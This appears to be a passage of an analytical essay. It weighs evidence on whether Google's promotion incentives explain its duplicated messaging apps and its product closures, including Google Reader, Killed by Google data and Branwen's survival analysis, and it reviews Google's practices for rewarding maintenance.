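Allo and Duo are the best evidence that Google preferred new apps to repairs. Duo came from the team that created WebRTC, a technology for audio and video calls in web browsers. Hangouts also used WebRTC, and BlogGeek.me asked why Google hadn't built Duo's improvements into Hangouts. Mayur Kamat, the first product manager for Hangouts, partly answers this in his episode of *Lenny's Podcast*. He recalls that people at Google decided Hangouts was "not going anywhere" and that they would start Allo.

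At other times, Google consolidated its messaging apps. It combined three services in 2013, moved Allo's features into an existing app in 2018, and merged Duo with Meet in 2022. It announced the Duo merger only weeks after GRAD replaced Perf, so much of the planning probably took place under Perf. Promotion committees decided engineers' cases throughout these years, so their existence alone can't explain why Google combined its apps, split them up and then combined them again. But the committees may have made engineers more willing to join a new app than to stay with an old one.

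The departures are harder to interpret. Amit Fulay, who helped build Hangouts, Allo and Duo, left for Facebook in January 2018, less than sixteen months after Allo came out. Android Authority's *Head of Allo and Duo leaves Google and joins Facebook* (2018) found no stated reason. Fulay had worked on Google's communications apps since at least 2012, by his own dating of Hangouts, so he stayed well beyond one launch. Kamat's last project at Google was an attempt to salvage something from the failed Hangouts by turning it into a business product, which he says became Meet.

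Fulay's career gives some support to the promotion explanation. Yang (2023), in *Amit Fulay (VP, Microsoft)*, says that Fulay rose from product manager to group product manager in seven years at Google, and Fulay says he worked there on new products, not established businesses such as search. Working on launches evidently didn't prevent his promotion, but someone equally able might have risen as fast on search. Leaders also leave when their products fail, whether or not they have been promoted.

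Google+ Messenger and Talk duplicated each other in 2011. By 2016, however, a single group under Fox managed Allo, Duo, Hangouts and Messenger, according to VentureBeat. Google had formed the group about a year and a half before it announced Allo, and Fox publicly defended the overlap between the four apps. The overlap therefore doesn't appear to have come from engineers in different parts of the company launching rival apps unnoticed. If promotion incentives shaped the decision, they did so with senior management's approval.

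### Divisions, leaders, carriers and rivals

Google's separate consumer and business divisions explain its overlapping messaging apps after 2016 better than they explain the launch of Allo and Duo. By the end of 2018, Klainer was responsible for consumer communications, while Scott Johnston headed Hangouts Chat and Hangouts Meet, which Google sold to businesses. Slashdot's *Google Just Can't Get the Message* reproduces a Phandroid article that listed five surviving apps that December, some of which overlapped. The business division had its own customers to satisfy, so it would have had a reason to build its own chat and video apps even if nobody in it wanted a promotion. In 2020, Google put its consumer and business messaging teams under one executive, Javier Soltero, and it merged Duo and Meet two years later.

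New leaders also tended to bring new plans. Fox's group launched Allo and Duo. Sabharwal, who had led the team behind Google Photos, took over in 2018 as Google paused Allo and turned to RCS, and Android Central's *Google evolving Android Messages with new 'Chat' RCS features* reported that many people from Allo were working with him. Google may have chosen Sabharwal because it had already decided to change course, so the timing doesn't show whether the new leader or the new plan came first. Kamat makes a broader claim about leadership, that Google did well with business customers only after Sundar Pichai replaced Larry Page as chief executive.

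Apple controlled the texting app on every iPhone, so iMessage could send messages over the internet when possible and fall back to SMS when not, as 9to5Google describes. On Android, carriers could replace Google's texting app with their own. BlogGeek.me's *RCS now Google Messages. What's Next in Consumer Messaging?* argues that Google therefore had to work with them on RCS. The work was slow, and in 2019 the big American carriers announced a rival RCS plan. Google began offering RCS directly to users that year, and the carriers started adopting its Messages app in 2021.

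This helps explain why Google ran Allo and Messages side by side. Fulay says Allo and Duo were "more of a hedge" in case messaging through the carriers didn't work out. A company that hedges expects to drop one of the products, so closing Allo once Messages had grown would have fit the plan. But Allo had also failed to attract users, and Google might have closed it anyway. The earlier duplication of Talk on Google+ had nothing to do with texting, so the carriers weren't the reason for it.

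Competition seems to explain more of the launches. Fulay says that Google built Hangouts to compete with Facebook and missed the rise of WhatsApp and FaceTime, partly because Hangouts required a Google account. He says Google then built Allo and Duo to compete with WhatsApp, but offered nothing unique to people who already had it. He thought Google was also reacting to competitors, Zoom and Microsoft Teams, when it merged Meet and Duo.

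Competition doesn't fully explain why Google chose new apps, since a rival's success could just as well have led it to improve Hangouts. Phone-number registration was a real difference, but Google could have added it to Hangouts. Google may also have been following an industry trend. The Ringer noted that Facebook was splitting features off into separate apps too, a practice known as unbundling, so the idea wasn't unique to Google or its promotion committees.

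### What insiders have said about promotion

Neither Fulay nor Kamat mentions promotion when explaining what went wrong. Fulay says that Google chased competitors and tried to solve its own problems instead of its users'. Kamat blames a product built for the wrong audience and a company unsuited to social products. He says that thousands of people worked on Hangouts and that Page sat with the team, which suggests that senior leaders drove the project. Both men helped build the apps and may not have wanted to suggest that anyone did so for personal advancement. Still, they have firsthand knowledge that most people who blame promotion lack. Gizmodo took the promotion explanation from a Reddit user, and The Pragmatic Engineer, which also applies it to Google's chat apps, is an outside publication.

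The most detailed account linking promotion to messaging is a December 2018 Slashdot comment. The commenter writes as if from inside Google but is unidentified, so the comment is weak evidence, though the process it describes is plausible. According to the commenter, engineers mostly choose their own teams and look for work with a large impact, which Google measures mainly by how many people use a product. A successful new product is the best route to promotion. Messaging attracts engineers because it looks easy and almost everyone might use it every day. They build an app, but it doesn't get hundreds of millions of people to switch. Growth stalls and engineers leave for more promising work, until the few who remain can't keep up with maintenance and Google closes the app.

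The commenter says that Google rewards successful products, and that even great work on something nobody uses counts as low impact. If so, the builders of a failed app might get little credit for launching it. Lynch, by contrast, thought committees couldn't see the value of maintaining a system Google already depended on. The commenter also says that Google rewards less visible work, such as building internal infrastructure, and that letting engineers choose their projects works well in most of the company.

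The commenter's explanation is more convincing for what happened to apps after launch than for why Google launched them. Fox and other executives may have decided that Google needed Allo for strategic reasons, and engineers may then have left because work on a struggling app would add little to a promotion packet. Checking this would require knowing when Allo's engineers transferred and what they put in their packets, and Google hasn't published either.

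## Google Reader and the record of closed products

Google Reader had no successor, unlike Google's closed messaging apps, most of whose users could move to another Google app. In its 2023 history of Reader, The Verge traced Google's reputation for abandoning products to this closure. *Who killed Google Reader?* (Pam, 2023) quotes that history at length.

Google launched Reader, a feed reader, in October 2005 and closed it on 1 July 2013. Reader used an open format called RSS to collect new posts in one place from all the websites a person subscribed to.

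### A team that management wanted elsewhere

At its peak, Reader had about a dozen staff and more than 30 million users, according to 9to5Google's *An interesting look back at why Google Reader was killed* (2023). Google's executives were used to products with hundreds of millions of users, and many thought Reader should be a feature of another product, such as Gmail. A sign in the team's workspace always showed zero days since the last threat of cancellation.

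Brian Shih became Reader's product manager in 2008. Branwen's *Predicting Google closures* quotes him as recalling that management threatened at least three times to move the team to other projects. These were OpenSocial, a platform for social apps, in 2008, the social network Buzz in 2009, and Google+ in 2010. Shih thought managers wanted the Reader team because it understood social software.

Accounts differ on how many of Reader's team moved to Google+. According to 9to5Google, Google+ poached many of them towards the end, but Shih says that most of the engineers chose not to join it. Either way, senior managers were pulling people off Reader for a project they considered more important. Shih's account doesn't fit the usual story of promotion-driven development, in which engineers desert a product for the sake of their own careers.

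The Verge's history describes Reader as neither flashy nor "a savvy career move" for the people who built it. This supports the critics' view of what Google rewarded, but it also shows that some engineers would work on a product for years without much hope of reward. Chris Wetherell, one of Reader's creators, spent four years on it.

In early 2011, Google put Reader into maintenance mode, which meant that engineers fixed only critical faults. Later that year, it replaced Reader's sharing features with those of Google+. In *10th Anniversary of Google Reader Shutdown* (2023), Mihai Parparita, one of the last engineers on the product, describes what maintenance was like by then. A redesign had made links black, so users couldn't easily recognize them. He fixed this in his "20% time", the part of the week that Google let engineers spend on their own projects, and announced the fix from Reader's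 Twitter account. A few hours later, someone in marketing told him to clear all future tweets with them. Vic Gundotra, the executive in charge of Google+, had asked staff to limit communication about Reader so that users wouldn't think anyone was still working on it.

A committee couldn't tell how valuable Lynch's repairs to his data pipeline were. Parparita's users could see his repair, but an executive didn't want them to hear about it. Giving maintenance more credit in promotion packets wouldn't have changed Gundotra's plans for Google+.

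### Why Google closed Reader

Google announced the closure of Google Reader on 13 March 2013. Urs Hölzle, a senior vice president, wrote that Reader had a loyal following but that its usage had declined over the years. Buttondown's *Google Reader was building the wrong future* also quotes him arguing that Google needed to focus, because otherwise "we spread ourselves too thin and lack impact".

Former staff disputed the decline. Jenna Bilotta, who left Google in November 2011, said Reader's numbers were still rising when she left. Shih thought that usage probably flattened or fell after Google stopped developing Reader and moved its sharing features to Google+. He and Hölzle could both be right, in which case low use was a real reason for closing Reader in 2013, but Google had helped cause it two years earlier. Fortune (2013) pointed out that Reader still sent more visitors to websites than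 Google+ did.

The shutdown's timing had a technical cause, according to *Google Reader Shutdown Tidbits* (2024), Parparita's notes from a June 2013 lunch with Alan Green, the last engineer on Reader. Google had changed so much of its shared infrastructure that Reader's code no longer worked with it. Nobody could release a new version, and there had been no release for about six months. Reader also still held data from deleted accounts, contrary to Google's rules, though Green called this a slight factor. He said politics hadn't really influenced the decision, because leaving Reader running would have been the easiest political choice.

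Green's account is second-hand, but he was better placed than anyone to know the state of the code. His account also makes it hard to treat the maintenance burden as an alternative to the other explanations. Other teams at Google kept changing the systems beneath an unstaffed product. Once management had withdrawn the engineers who could have kept up with those changes, repairs that had been routine took much more work, and closing the product became easier than fixing it.

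Reader would have been costly in any case. Wetherell told Malik, in *Google Reader lived on borrowed time*, that Reader depended on Google's web crawler and on a separate team that worked on recommendations. He said nobody had ever tried to make money from it, although staff had proposed several ways to do so. In *Google closes book on Reader news story service* (2013), Rob Enderle, an outside analyst, defended the closure as good governance by a company with limited resources.

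Promotion comes up only once in Parparita's notes. Several directors and vice presidents refused to sign the company's announcement because they expected abuse from Reader's users. The publicity staff then asked Green, who said he would sign if they made him a director. He heard no more about it, and Hölzle signed the announcement instead.

None of the former team members in these accounts blames promotion committees for the closure. They mainly complain that executives wanted a social network to compete with Facebook and never saw much value in Reader. Promotion incentives might have made it harder to find replacements for the engineers who left, but management wasn't looking for any.

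### What Killed by Google counts

The best-known record of such closures is Killed by Google, a website that the developer Cody Ogden made and volunteers help to update. The list had 149 entries in March 2019, according to The Next Web's *Killed By Google is a digital graveyard of the company’s dead products* (2019), and nearly 200 a year later, according to 9to5Google. In about July 2026, it had roughly 307, including two products that Google had yet to close.

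Some of that growth came from adding older closures. About 175 of the products now on the list had already closed by early April 2019, so volunteers must have added about 26 of them afterwards. Under Killed by Google's instructions, volunteers propose an entry by supplying the product's details and a one-sentence description. An automatic test then checks that the values are valid, but not whether the item was a separate product or whether Google actually abandoned it.

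The list takes a broad view of both questions:

- Google renamed some of the products. Tez, an Indian payment service, became Google Pay, and Grand Central became Google Voice.
- It merged others into products that still exist. Word Lens, which translated text seen through a phone's camera, became part of Google Translate, and Duo became part of Meet.
- It bought some companies mainly for their staff or technology. SlickLogin never released anything after Google acquired it.
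- Some entries are features or versions, such as annotations on YouTube videos and the YouTube app for the Nintendo Wii. Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, was a project that Google never launched.

The list's ages can also overstate how long Google owned a product. It gives Dropcam, a line of cameras, an age of about 15 years, but Google bought it in 2014 and owned it for only about ten.

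Even a perfect list of closures couldn't show that Google closes products unusually often. *Did you use these?*, a May 2026 chart of the same data by sheets.works, gives an average of 14 closures a year. That would be a closure rate of 1.4 per cent if Google had 1,000 products open in a typical year, or 7 per cent if it had 200. The list leaves out products that survived, so it can't supply the total. A comparison would also require the same figures for other companies, counted by the same rules. A company that launches many experiments will close more products than a cautious one, even if each launch has the same chance of surviving.

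### Branwen's survival analysis

After Google announced Reader's closure, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, tried to extend the record to products that were still open. He started from a Guardian article that had found that 39 closed products lasted an average of 1,459 days, or four years. He points out that this average is a poor guide to the life of a product that is still open, because it may never close. The 5.2-year average that sheets.works reports has the same fault.

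Branwen collected 350 products that Google had launched by March 2013, using press reports, company histories and archived web pages. Google had closed, or announced it would close, 123 of them (35 per cent). He used a stricter definition of closure than Ogden, counting a product as alive if Google had merged it into another or handed it to somebody else to run. Writely, the word processor that became part of Google Docs, therefore counts as alive in his data but dead on Killed by Google. He also counted products as alive if Google had badly neglected them but not closed them, so his figures don't measure poor maintenance.

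The products had been open for an average of 1,511 days by the end of the study, which comes to about 1,450 years in total. Google closed about 8.5 products for every 100 years of product life. Branwen studied only Google, so the study does not include another company's rate for comparison.

To estimate how long products last, he used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. It estimates the chance that a product will last beyond age t as

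S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

where dᵢ is the number of products that closed at age i, nᵢ is the number still under observation just before that age, and the product runs over every closure age up to t. Suppose Google launched five products. It closed one after a year and another after three, and the other three are still open at ages two, four and five. The closed products lasted two years on average. But four of the five survived their first closure date, and two of the three observed at age three survived the next. The estimated chance of lasting more than three years is 4/5 × 2/3, or 53 per cent.

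From the real data, Branwen estimated a median life of 2,824 days, or about 7.7 years. By his dates, Reader lasted exactly that long, so about half of the products would be expected to outlast it. The 95 per cent confidence interval starts at 2,095 days and has no upper limit because too few products had closed. These figures don't support The Verge's remark, quoted in *How Google Reader died*, that Google "kills almost everything" because almost nothing reaches the scale its executives expect.

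The risk of closure was highest early in a product's life and fell later. This pattern fits engineers launching products, winning promotion and moving on, but it also fits Google trying many ideas and quickly closing those that few people used. Branwen preferred the second explanation, but his data cannot distinguish between the two.

He then fitted a Cox model, which estimates how much each characteristic raises or lowers the risk of closure at any given age. A hazard ratio of 2 means that a product with the characteristic is twice as likely to close in the next short period as a similar product without it.

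| Characteristic | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Social product | 1.94 | 1.16–3.25 |
| Came from an acquisition | 1.14 | 0.69–1.88 |
| Open source, or others could continue it | 1.15 | 0.65–2.05 |
| Earned money directly | 0.84 | 0.53–1.32 |
| Web service, compared with "other" products | 3.64 | 0.88–15.06 |
| Web hits, for each unit on a natural-log scale | 0.75 | 0.70–0.80 |

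Only two of these results are statistically significant. Social products were nearly twice as likely to close, although the essay's abstract wrongly lists them among the longer-lived. A product with ten times as many web hits, after an adjustment for the growth of the web, had about half the risk of closing. Branwen didn't fully trust this measure because he ran the searches in April 2013, after many of the products had closed, and a closure can change how much people write about a product. But the result fits Google's usual explanation that it closes products that few people use.

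The model has no variable for staffing, promotions or the departure of a product's founders, so it can't test the promotion explanation directly. A promotion effect could still explain some of its results. For example, if engineers avoided unpopular products because work on them made a weak case for promotion, web hits would predict closure partly for that reason.

Branwen's dates are more useful because they show that closures bunched in late 2011 and 2012, after Larry Page became chief executive in April 2011 and announced that Google would put "more wood behind fewer arrows". The chart at sheets.works shows 49 closures in those two years and another peak of 37 in 2019, under Sundar Pichai. As with the messaging apps, Google had promotion committees throughout, so they might explain why it had so many weak products to close, but not the timing of the closures.

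Closures also peaked in September, March and April. Rachel Kroll, a former Google engineer whom Branwen quotes, suggested that products were doomed when the people looking after them left, as interns do in September to return to university and employees used to do in the spring after collecting their annual bonuses. If she is right, a product's survival could depend on a few people, and bonuses could affect when they left. But Google announced closures in batches, as it did with Reader, so a few large batches could also have produced the peaks.

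### How the forecasts fared

Branwen published five-year forecasts for 15 products. By his count, 14 were still open in March 2018, and only Project Glass, Google's computerized spectacles, had closed. The model's probabilities add up to about 11.4 survivors, which was too low. It gave Google Docs a 63 per cent chance of surviving and Google Calendar 66 per cent, which Branwen thought absurd at the time because businesses depended on both. His own guesses add up to 12.3 survivors, and their average squared error was slightly smaller, at 0.074 compared with the model's 0.083.

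This was an easy test because Branwen chose the 15 for interest and most were famous. Google+ counts as a survivor, but Google announced seven months later that it would end the consumer version.

The lists of the safest and riskiest products had mixed success. Schemer, a service for finding things to do, topped the risky list, and Google closed it within about a year. Correlate, which compared the popularity of search terms, was also on that list but lasted until late 2019. Picasa and Google Toolbar were among the ten safest, although Branwen doubted this because Google was neglecting both. Google closed Picasa within about three years and Toolbar in 2021. In these two cases, visible neglect predicted closure better than anything in the model, which suggests that adding a measure of maintenance would have improved the model.

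### Yegge on who pays for a closure

Steve Yegge, a former Google engineer, described closures from the customer's side in his August 2020 essay *Dear Google Cloud: Your Deprecation Policy Is Killing You*. Google Cloud rents computing services to other businesses, whose programs use those services through published interfaces. Deprecating an interface means warning customers to stop using it, usually because it will be removed. Yegge argued that this spares Google's engineers the work of supporting the old interface but forces every customer to drop other plans and rewrite working code. He contrasted Google's approach with that of the developers of long-lived systems such as the text editor Emacs, who go to great trouble to keep old programs running, and he expected Google to lose customers over its policy.

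In a hypothetical case, an old interface costs Google $200,000 a year to support, and removing it makes 2,000 customers spend $5,000 each on new code. The customers lose $10 million, which is as much as Google would save in 50 years. Removing the interface could still make sense for Google, because other companies pay the $10 million.

Yegge's argument doesn't depend on promotion, since a company that promoted people by seniority could also shift work onto its customers. But the two problems can reinforce each other, because an engineer who builds the replacement can describe the launch in a promotion packet without mentioning the customers' extra work. Reader's closure resembles this process within Google, where other teams improved the shared infrastructure and each product had to find the staff to keep up.

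Removing old interfaces can also be good maintenance. Engineers have to secure and test every old version they support, which leaves them less time for the current one. Yegge's complaint is strongest when Google retires something that still works and gives customers no easy way to move.

### Closures since 2022

In January 2023, eight months after the move to GRAD, Google announced about 12,000 job cuts. If cost-cutting led to a wave of closures like those of 2011 and 2012, the wave should appear on Killed by Google. The list gives only approximate dates, but the closures can be grouped into years that run from July to July.

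| Year to July | Closures on the list |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 33 |
| 2021 | 30 |
| 2022 | 23 |
| 2023 | 17 |
| 2024 | 11 |
| 2025 | 3 |
| 2026 | 6 |

The number of closures fell. Volunteers may still add closures from recent years to the list, but it was only about 15 per cent short in 2019, and most of the decline would remain if it were equally incomplete now. Cost cuts may explain particular closures since 2022, but they evidently didn't increase the total.

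The number of closures was already falling under Perf, and most products that Google closed in the first years of GRAD had launched under Perf, so GRAD doesn't deserve credit for the decline. Google may also have launched fewer products after 2019 or had fewer weak ones left.

Between December 2025 and July 2026, Google closed the project-tracking tool Tables, a trial version of the Steam games service for Chromebooks, and a service that searched for users' leaked personal data. It also ended outside access to Tenor's GIF library and closed two AI apps, the image generator Pixel Studio after almost two years and the virtual clothes try-on app Doppl after ten months. Firebase Studio, an AI programming tool, is due to close in 2027 after almost three years, and the desktop program Google Earth Pro is due to close the same year after about 26.

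The list's one-line entries don't include Google's reasons for these decisions. But Doppl, Pixel Studio and Firebase Studio all appeared after Google abolished the old promotion committees, so Google kept launching short-lived products after Perf ended. Doppl was an experiment from Google Labs, which exists to try out ideas, and ten months may have been long enough to learn that this one didn't work. AI products also become outdated quickly, and a general-purpose model can replace a specialized app.

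### Data that could isolate the effect of promotion

Low use and changes of strategy explain the timing of Google's closures better than promotion incentives do. If promotion incentives contributed, they probably did so earlier, by affecting which products engineers started and how many engineers stayed to maintain them. Researchers could check this with Google's personnel records, but not with public lists of closed products.

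The simplest test would be to track engineers after each of Perf's promotion rounds, whose dates didn't depend on how any one product was doing. If engineers stayed on a product only until it earned them a promotion, those who were promoted should have been more likely to leave it soon afterwards than colleagues on the same product who were turned down. The fairest comparison would be between candidates whom committees narrowly accepted and those they narrowly rejected, since their work was presumably of similar quality. Rejected candidates may also leave in frustration, as Lynch did, so researchers would have to separate transfers within Google from resignations.

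A second test would examine whether those departures affected the products. Researchers would need monthly data on each product's usage, revenue, running cost, number of engineers and backlog of unfixed bugs. They could then add the departure of newly promoted engineers to a model like Branwen's. If products that lost these engineers after a promotion round were more likely to decay and close than products with similar usage and cost that kept theirs, promotion would have had an effect independent of usage and cost.

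Comparing closure rates before and after 2022 would require a complete list of launches. For example, one could compare the share of products launched in 2017 that were still open three years later with the same share for 2023. But the job cuts and the turn to AI came soon after the new review system, so a simple comparison couldn't separate the effects of all three. Other large technology companies also cut jobs and turned to AI in those years, and some kept their promotion rules. If Google's products began to last longer and theirs didn't, the change in reviews would be a more likely explanation.

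## How Google tried to reward maintenance

Google refused to promote Lynch and closed a long list of products, but it did place some value on maintenance. Under Perf, it employed more than a thousand specialists to keep its services running, paid central teams to update other people's code, and surveyed engineers every quarter about the state of their systems. Some of these measures let people build careers on maintenance, while others brought only thanks or a small bonus.

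### Site reliability engineering

Site reliability engineers (SREs) keep Google's services running. According to Dice's *How Google Tests Its Massive Infrastructure* (2016), Google long ago created separate career tracks for SREs, test engineers and release engineers. SREs had their own levels, so they didn't have to become ordinary software engineers to move up. Google accepted slightly weaker programmers as SREs if they had other skills to compensate, such as expertise in networks. It had a few hundred SREs in 2006 and more than 1,000 about ten years later, according to the concluding chapter of Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (O'Reilly).

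An earlier chapter, Google's *Eliminating Toil*, separates SREs' work into engineering and "toil". Toil is manual, repetitive work on a live service. Typically, it can be automated, brings no lasting improvement, and increases as the service grows. Google counts responding to an alert as toil, but not reorganizing all of a service's alerts, which may be just as tedious, because that improves the service permanently.

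Google wanted every SRE to spend less than half their time on toil and at least half on engineering projects, averaged over a few quarters or a year. SREs took turns being on call for urgent problems, usually spending one week as the main contact and one as the backup in each cycle. In a team of six, this alone took up a third of each person's time. In Google's quarterly surveys, the time SREs reported spending on toil averaged about 33 per cent, but some reported none and others 80 per cent.

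The limit protected the time SREs needed for projects they could put in a promotion packet. Without it, Google warns, developers have a reason to hand more and more of their routine work to any team willing to take it. Google also told SREs about the limit when it hired them, so a manager who let toil exceed it would be breaking a promise.

In the same chapter, Google says it rewards tedious work that is unavoidable and has a large benefit, but that "you can't make a career out of grunge". SREs who spend too little time on projects can expect their career progress to slow or stop. Therefore, SREs built their careers mainly on maintenance that left a lasting improvement, and Google didn't promote them simply for keeping a service alive.

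By this standard, most of Lynch's work on his data pipeline was engineering, because it made the system permanently easier to run. Promotion judges who thought like SREs might have valued this work more than his committee did, although Google doesn't say in the chapter whether SREs judged each other's promotions. Lynch would still have needed figures. SREs could get some of theirs from error budgets, which set in advance how much a service may fail over a given period.

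The arrangement resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's suggestion of dividing the jobs. Dividing them attracts ambitious people to maintenance only if the firm judges those people by a different standard, which Google could do through SREs' separate levels.

One team of SREs, the launch coordination engineers, focused on launches. *Reliable Launches at Scale* (2017), a talk on their work, describes them as auditing new products and features for reliability, liaising between the teams involved, and acting as gatekeepers. Google recounts that one launch included several of what engineers called "Make-children-cry switches", which could turn off parts of the launch if they threatened the company's services.

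Unlike most engineers who prevented outages, launch coordination engineers could point to specific launches and the faults they had found in each. But the team audited products at the start of their lives, and most maintenance comes later.

### Updating and removing old code

Google has been less consistent about who maintains the code that its products share. In 2006, a mostly volunteer group upgraded the company's compiler, the program that turns code into software a computer can run, for the first time in about five years. Most of Google's several thousand engineers had never been through such a change. The upgrade was painful, and the volunteers risked blame for anything that broke. This account is from the book *Software Engineering at Google* (2020), which has the same title as Henderson's paper and is available on the Abseil site. The book estimates that Google might have ended up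 paying 25 per cent more for computing if it had given up on upgrades.

In 2012, Google introduced the Churn Rule, which required a team that changed shared infrastructure to either move other teams to the new version itself or make the change without breaking their code. Under a second rule, the Beyoncé Rule, if an infrastructure change broke a product and the company's automatic tests hadn't caught the problem, the product team was at fault for not having written a suitable test. The name comes from the rule's informal version, "If you liked it, you should have put a CI test on it", where CI stands for continuous integration, Google's system for running those tests.

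Maintainers needed this protection because, as Lynch had found, their work can make things look worse.

Wright, in *Large-Scale Changes*, another chapter of the 2020 book, explains how infrastructure teams updated code across the company:

1. An engineer writes a short document giving the reason for the change and estimating its size.
2. About a dozen people with oversight of such changes discuss it and almost always approve it.
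3. The engineer generates the new code, as far as possible automatically.
4. A tool called Rosie splits the change into small pieces, tests each one and sends it to a reviewer.

A few dozen engineers supported tens of thousands of others and could make thousands of changes a day. The largest series of changes removed more than a billion lines of code in three days.

The alternative was to order every team to update its own code by a deadline. Wright calls this an unfunded mandate. Each team would have to learn the same things from scratch, and the benefits were usually spread too thinly for any one team to care. Someone at Google had to do the work either way, but a central team did it with less effort and made that effort visible.

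The Churn Rule covered only Google's internal users, not the Google Cloud customers in Yegge's complaint. It also didn't protect Google Reader from changes to the company's shared infrastructure. Some of those changes may have come before the rule, or other teams may not have followed it.

Wright doesn't discuss promotion. But an engineer who had led one of these changes would have had evidence of a kind Lynch lacked for his pipeline: a written proposal, the approval of senior colleagues, and an exact count of the files changed.

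Removing a whole system brings less recognition. The deprecation chapter of a book by Google engineers, available on Abseil, gives several reasons. The cost of paying a team to remove an old system is easier to see than the cost of leaving it alone. If the team does its job well, the old system has no users left by the time it disappears, so few people outside the team notice. The chapter also acknowledges that many engineers are drawn to launching new systems and that Google's culture emphasizes building and shipping new products quickly, which is close to what the critics say.

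They propose putting named people in charge of each removal and agreeing on milestones. Google found it useful to recognize steps such as deleting a major component, just as it would recognize steps in building a new product. They present this recognition partly as good for morale and don't claim that promotion committees counted it. They also say that removal should be a team's main goal, because it otherwise loses out to work that seems more urgent, but then recommend this sort of clean-up for engineers' 20 per cent time. Parparita made a repair to Reader in his 20 per cent time, but the product still lacked staff.

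### The technical-debt surveys

Technical debt is the extra work that hurried or outdated code causes later. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison to debt in 1992. Releasing imperfect code is like taking out a loan, and the time people lose working around it is the interest.

Since 2018, Google has asked its engineers in a quarterly survey how much technical debt and unnecessary complexity hinder them. Ciera Jaspan and Collin Green, who study engineers' productivity at Google, describe the research in *Defining, Measuring, and Managing Technical Debt* (2023). They first wanted to find out what engineers meant by the term. They interviewed experts at the company and used the answers to write survey questions about the causes of debt and possible remedies. Engineers could also describe causes that weren't on the list. Jaspan and Green revised the list each quarter until fewer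 than 2 per cent of engineers chose "other". They ended up with ten categories, shown here from the most to the least common in the latest survey they report:

1. The team needs to move to a new system or is in the middle of doing so.
2. Documentation is missing, incomplete or hard to find.
3. Tests are poor or missing.
4. The code was badly designed, perhaps because someone rushed it or wrote it as a demonstration.
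5. Nobody has removed code that is dead or that something else has replaced.
6. The code has decayed or fallen behind current standards.
7. The team lacks expertise, often because people have left or it has inherited an abandoned project.
8. Other software that the code relies on is unstable or changes too fast.
9. Someone carried out a move to a new system badly or gave up halfway.
10. The process for releasing and monitoring the software needs work.

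Lynch's pipeline had at least the second, third and fifth of these problems. About three quarters of the surveyed engineers chose three categories or fewer.

Jaspan and Green then looked for ways to detect debt without asking anyone. They tested 117 measures of three kinds of debt: decayed code, missing expertise and the need to move to a new system. They thought, for example, that many "TODO" notes in the code might indicate decay. No single measure predicted engineers' answers, and linear models explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in those answers. A machine-learning model that combined the measures did better. More than 80 per cent of the problems it flagged were ones engineers had reported, but it found only 10 to 25 per cent of all the problems they reported.

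They suggest that this is partly because debt depends on what the code could be as well as on what it is. A program written in Python 2, an old version of the programming language, has no debt if Python 2 is all anyone needs. Once the company prefers Python 3, the same program needs rewriting, even though its code hasn't changed.

Lynch could count false alarms before and after a repair, but Google's researchers, who had far more data, couldn't find a general measure of how well engineers had maintained their code. This suggests that better data wouldn't be enough to solve the promotion problem. A promotion committee would still have needed to hear from people who worked with the code.

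However, the survey could measure change across large groups. Volunteers at Google formed a coalition that offered courses, tools and a guide to managing debt. Jaspan and Green report that the share of engineers who felt moderately to extremely hindered by debt or needless complexity then fell substantially, and that most now felt only slightly hindered or not at all. This was the largest change in any trend in the survey's five years.

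They don't give the percentages or compare teams that used the coalition's methods with teams that didn't. Only about a third of the engineers they invited each quarter replied, and how much debt bothered those engineers may have affected whether they replied. Still, most of the five years fell under Perf, so if the improvement was real, the old promotion committees didn't stop Google from reducing its technical debt.

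The survey was too small to help an individual's case for promotion. Google invited a third of its engineers each quarter, and a team of 100 would produce only nine or ten replies. If five out of ten engineers said that technical debt was hindering them, the true share in the team could easily be 30 percentage points higher or lower. A director could use the survey to track technical debt in a large department over several years, but nobody could use it to prove that one engineer's repairs had made a difference.

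### Job ladders, bonuses and bug-fixing days

Google wrote some work of this kind into its promotion standards. Google's *Knowledge Sharing*, also from the 2020 book, quotes the company's software engineering ladder, which sets standards for pay and promotion. Under the ladder, Google expects engineers to share knowledge and to have wider influence as they become more senior. At the highest levels, examples of leadership include mentoring junior staff and sustaining Google's community of engineers through code reviews, design reviews and teaching. Engineers could therefore get formal credit for work that improved other people's code. But the quoted passages don't mention repairing old systems.

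Google also had a rule, called "readability", that encouraged maintainable code without rewarding anyone for it. Someone certified in the relevant programming language had to approve most changes as clear and well written before they could enter the shared codebase. Around 20 per cent of engineers were taking part in the process at any time, and volunteers did the reviewing. Google's researchers found that certified engineers' changes took less time to review and submit, even after allowing for experience. Code with a short expected life was exempt, including the experimental products of Area 120, an internal workshop. Because the rule applies when an engineer writes the code, reviewers can catch some careless work that a promotion committee would never see. Lynch still lowered his standards, but the rule may have limited how far.

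Google's peer bonus program let any employee nominate any other for doing more than their job required, such as regularly answering questions on a mailing list. In 2017 the bonus was $100. *Employee recognition*, a 2023 article from Bonusly, which sells employee-reward software, gives a typical example of $175 to a colleague who wrote a useful database query. It also quotes a speaker who praised the design of Google's peer bonuses but said engineers didn't use them much.

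According to Google, peer bonuses stayed permanently on the recipient's award record, so an engineer could presumably mention them in a promotion packet. But a $175 bonus was small compared with the value of a promotion. It would cover about a tenth of the $1,800 that maintenance cost the engineer in the invented example who valued promotion at only $10,000. Google says the acknowledgement matters more than the money, which may have been true for engineers who already wanted to help.

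Google started a similar program in 2011 for people outside the company who worked on open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. Google (2019) said the aim was to support the sustainability of open source. Because the recipients didn't work for Google, it could offer them only recognition and a little money.

Organized bug-fixing days, or "fixits", depended even more on goodwill. CMCrossroads' *Testing on the Toilet* describes the Testing Grouplet, a group of engineers who spent their spare time persuading colleagues to write better tests. They tried weekly beer parties, talks and classes for new engineers, and yearly fixit days. They also posted one-page testing tips in the company's toilets. Wright considers thorough testing the best protection against old systems that nobody dares to touch, so the volunteers may have helped Google a great deal. But their account is about reaching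 engineers, and it doesn't indicate that anyone was promoted for this work.

Jaspan and Green describe four levels of technical-debt management and mention fixits at the lowest, where teams have no real process but may occasionally make a special effort to clean up. Teams at the higher levels track their debt and plan when to deal with it, and eventually make this part of their everyday work. A fixit gives engineers permission to spend a day on repairs, but it doesn't change their reasons for returning to their launches afterward.

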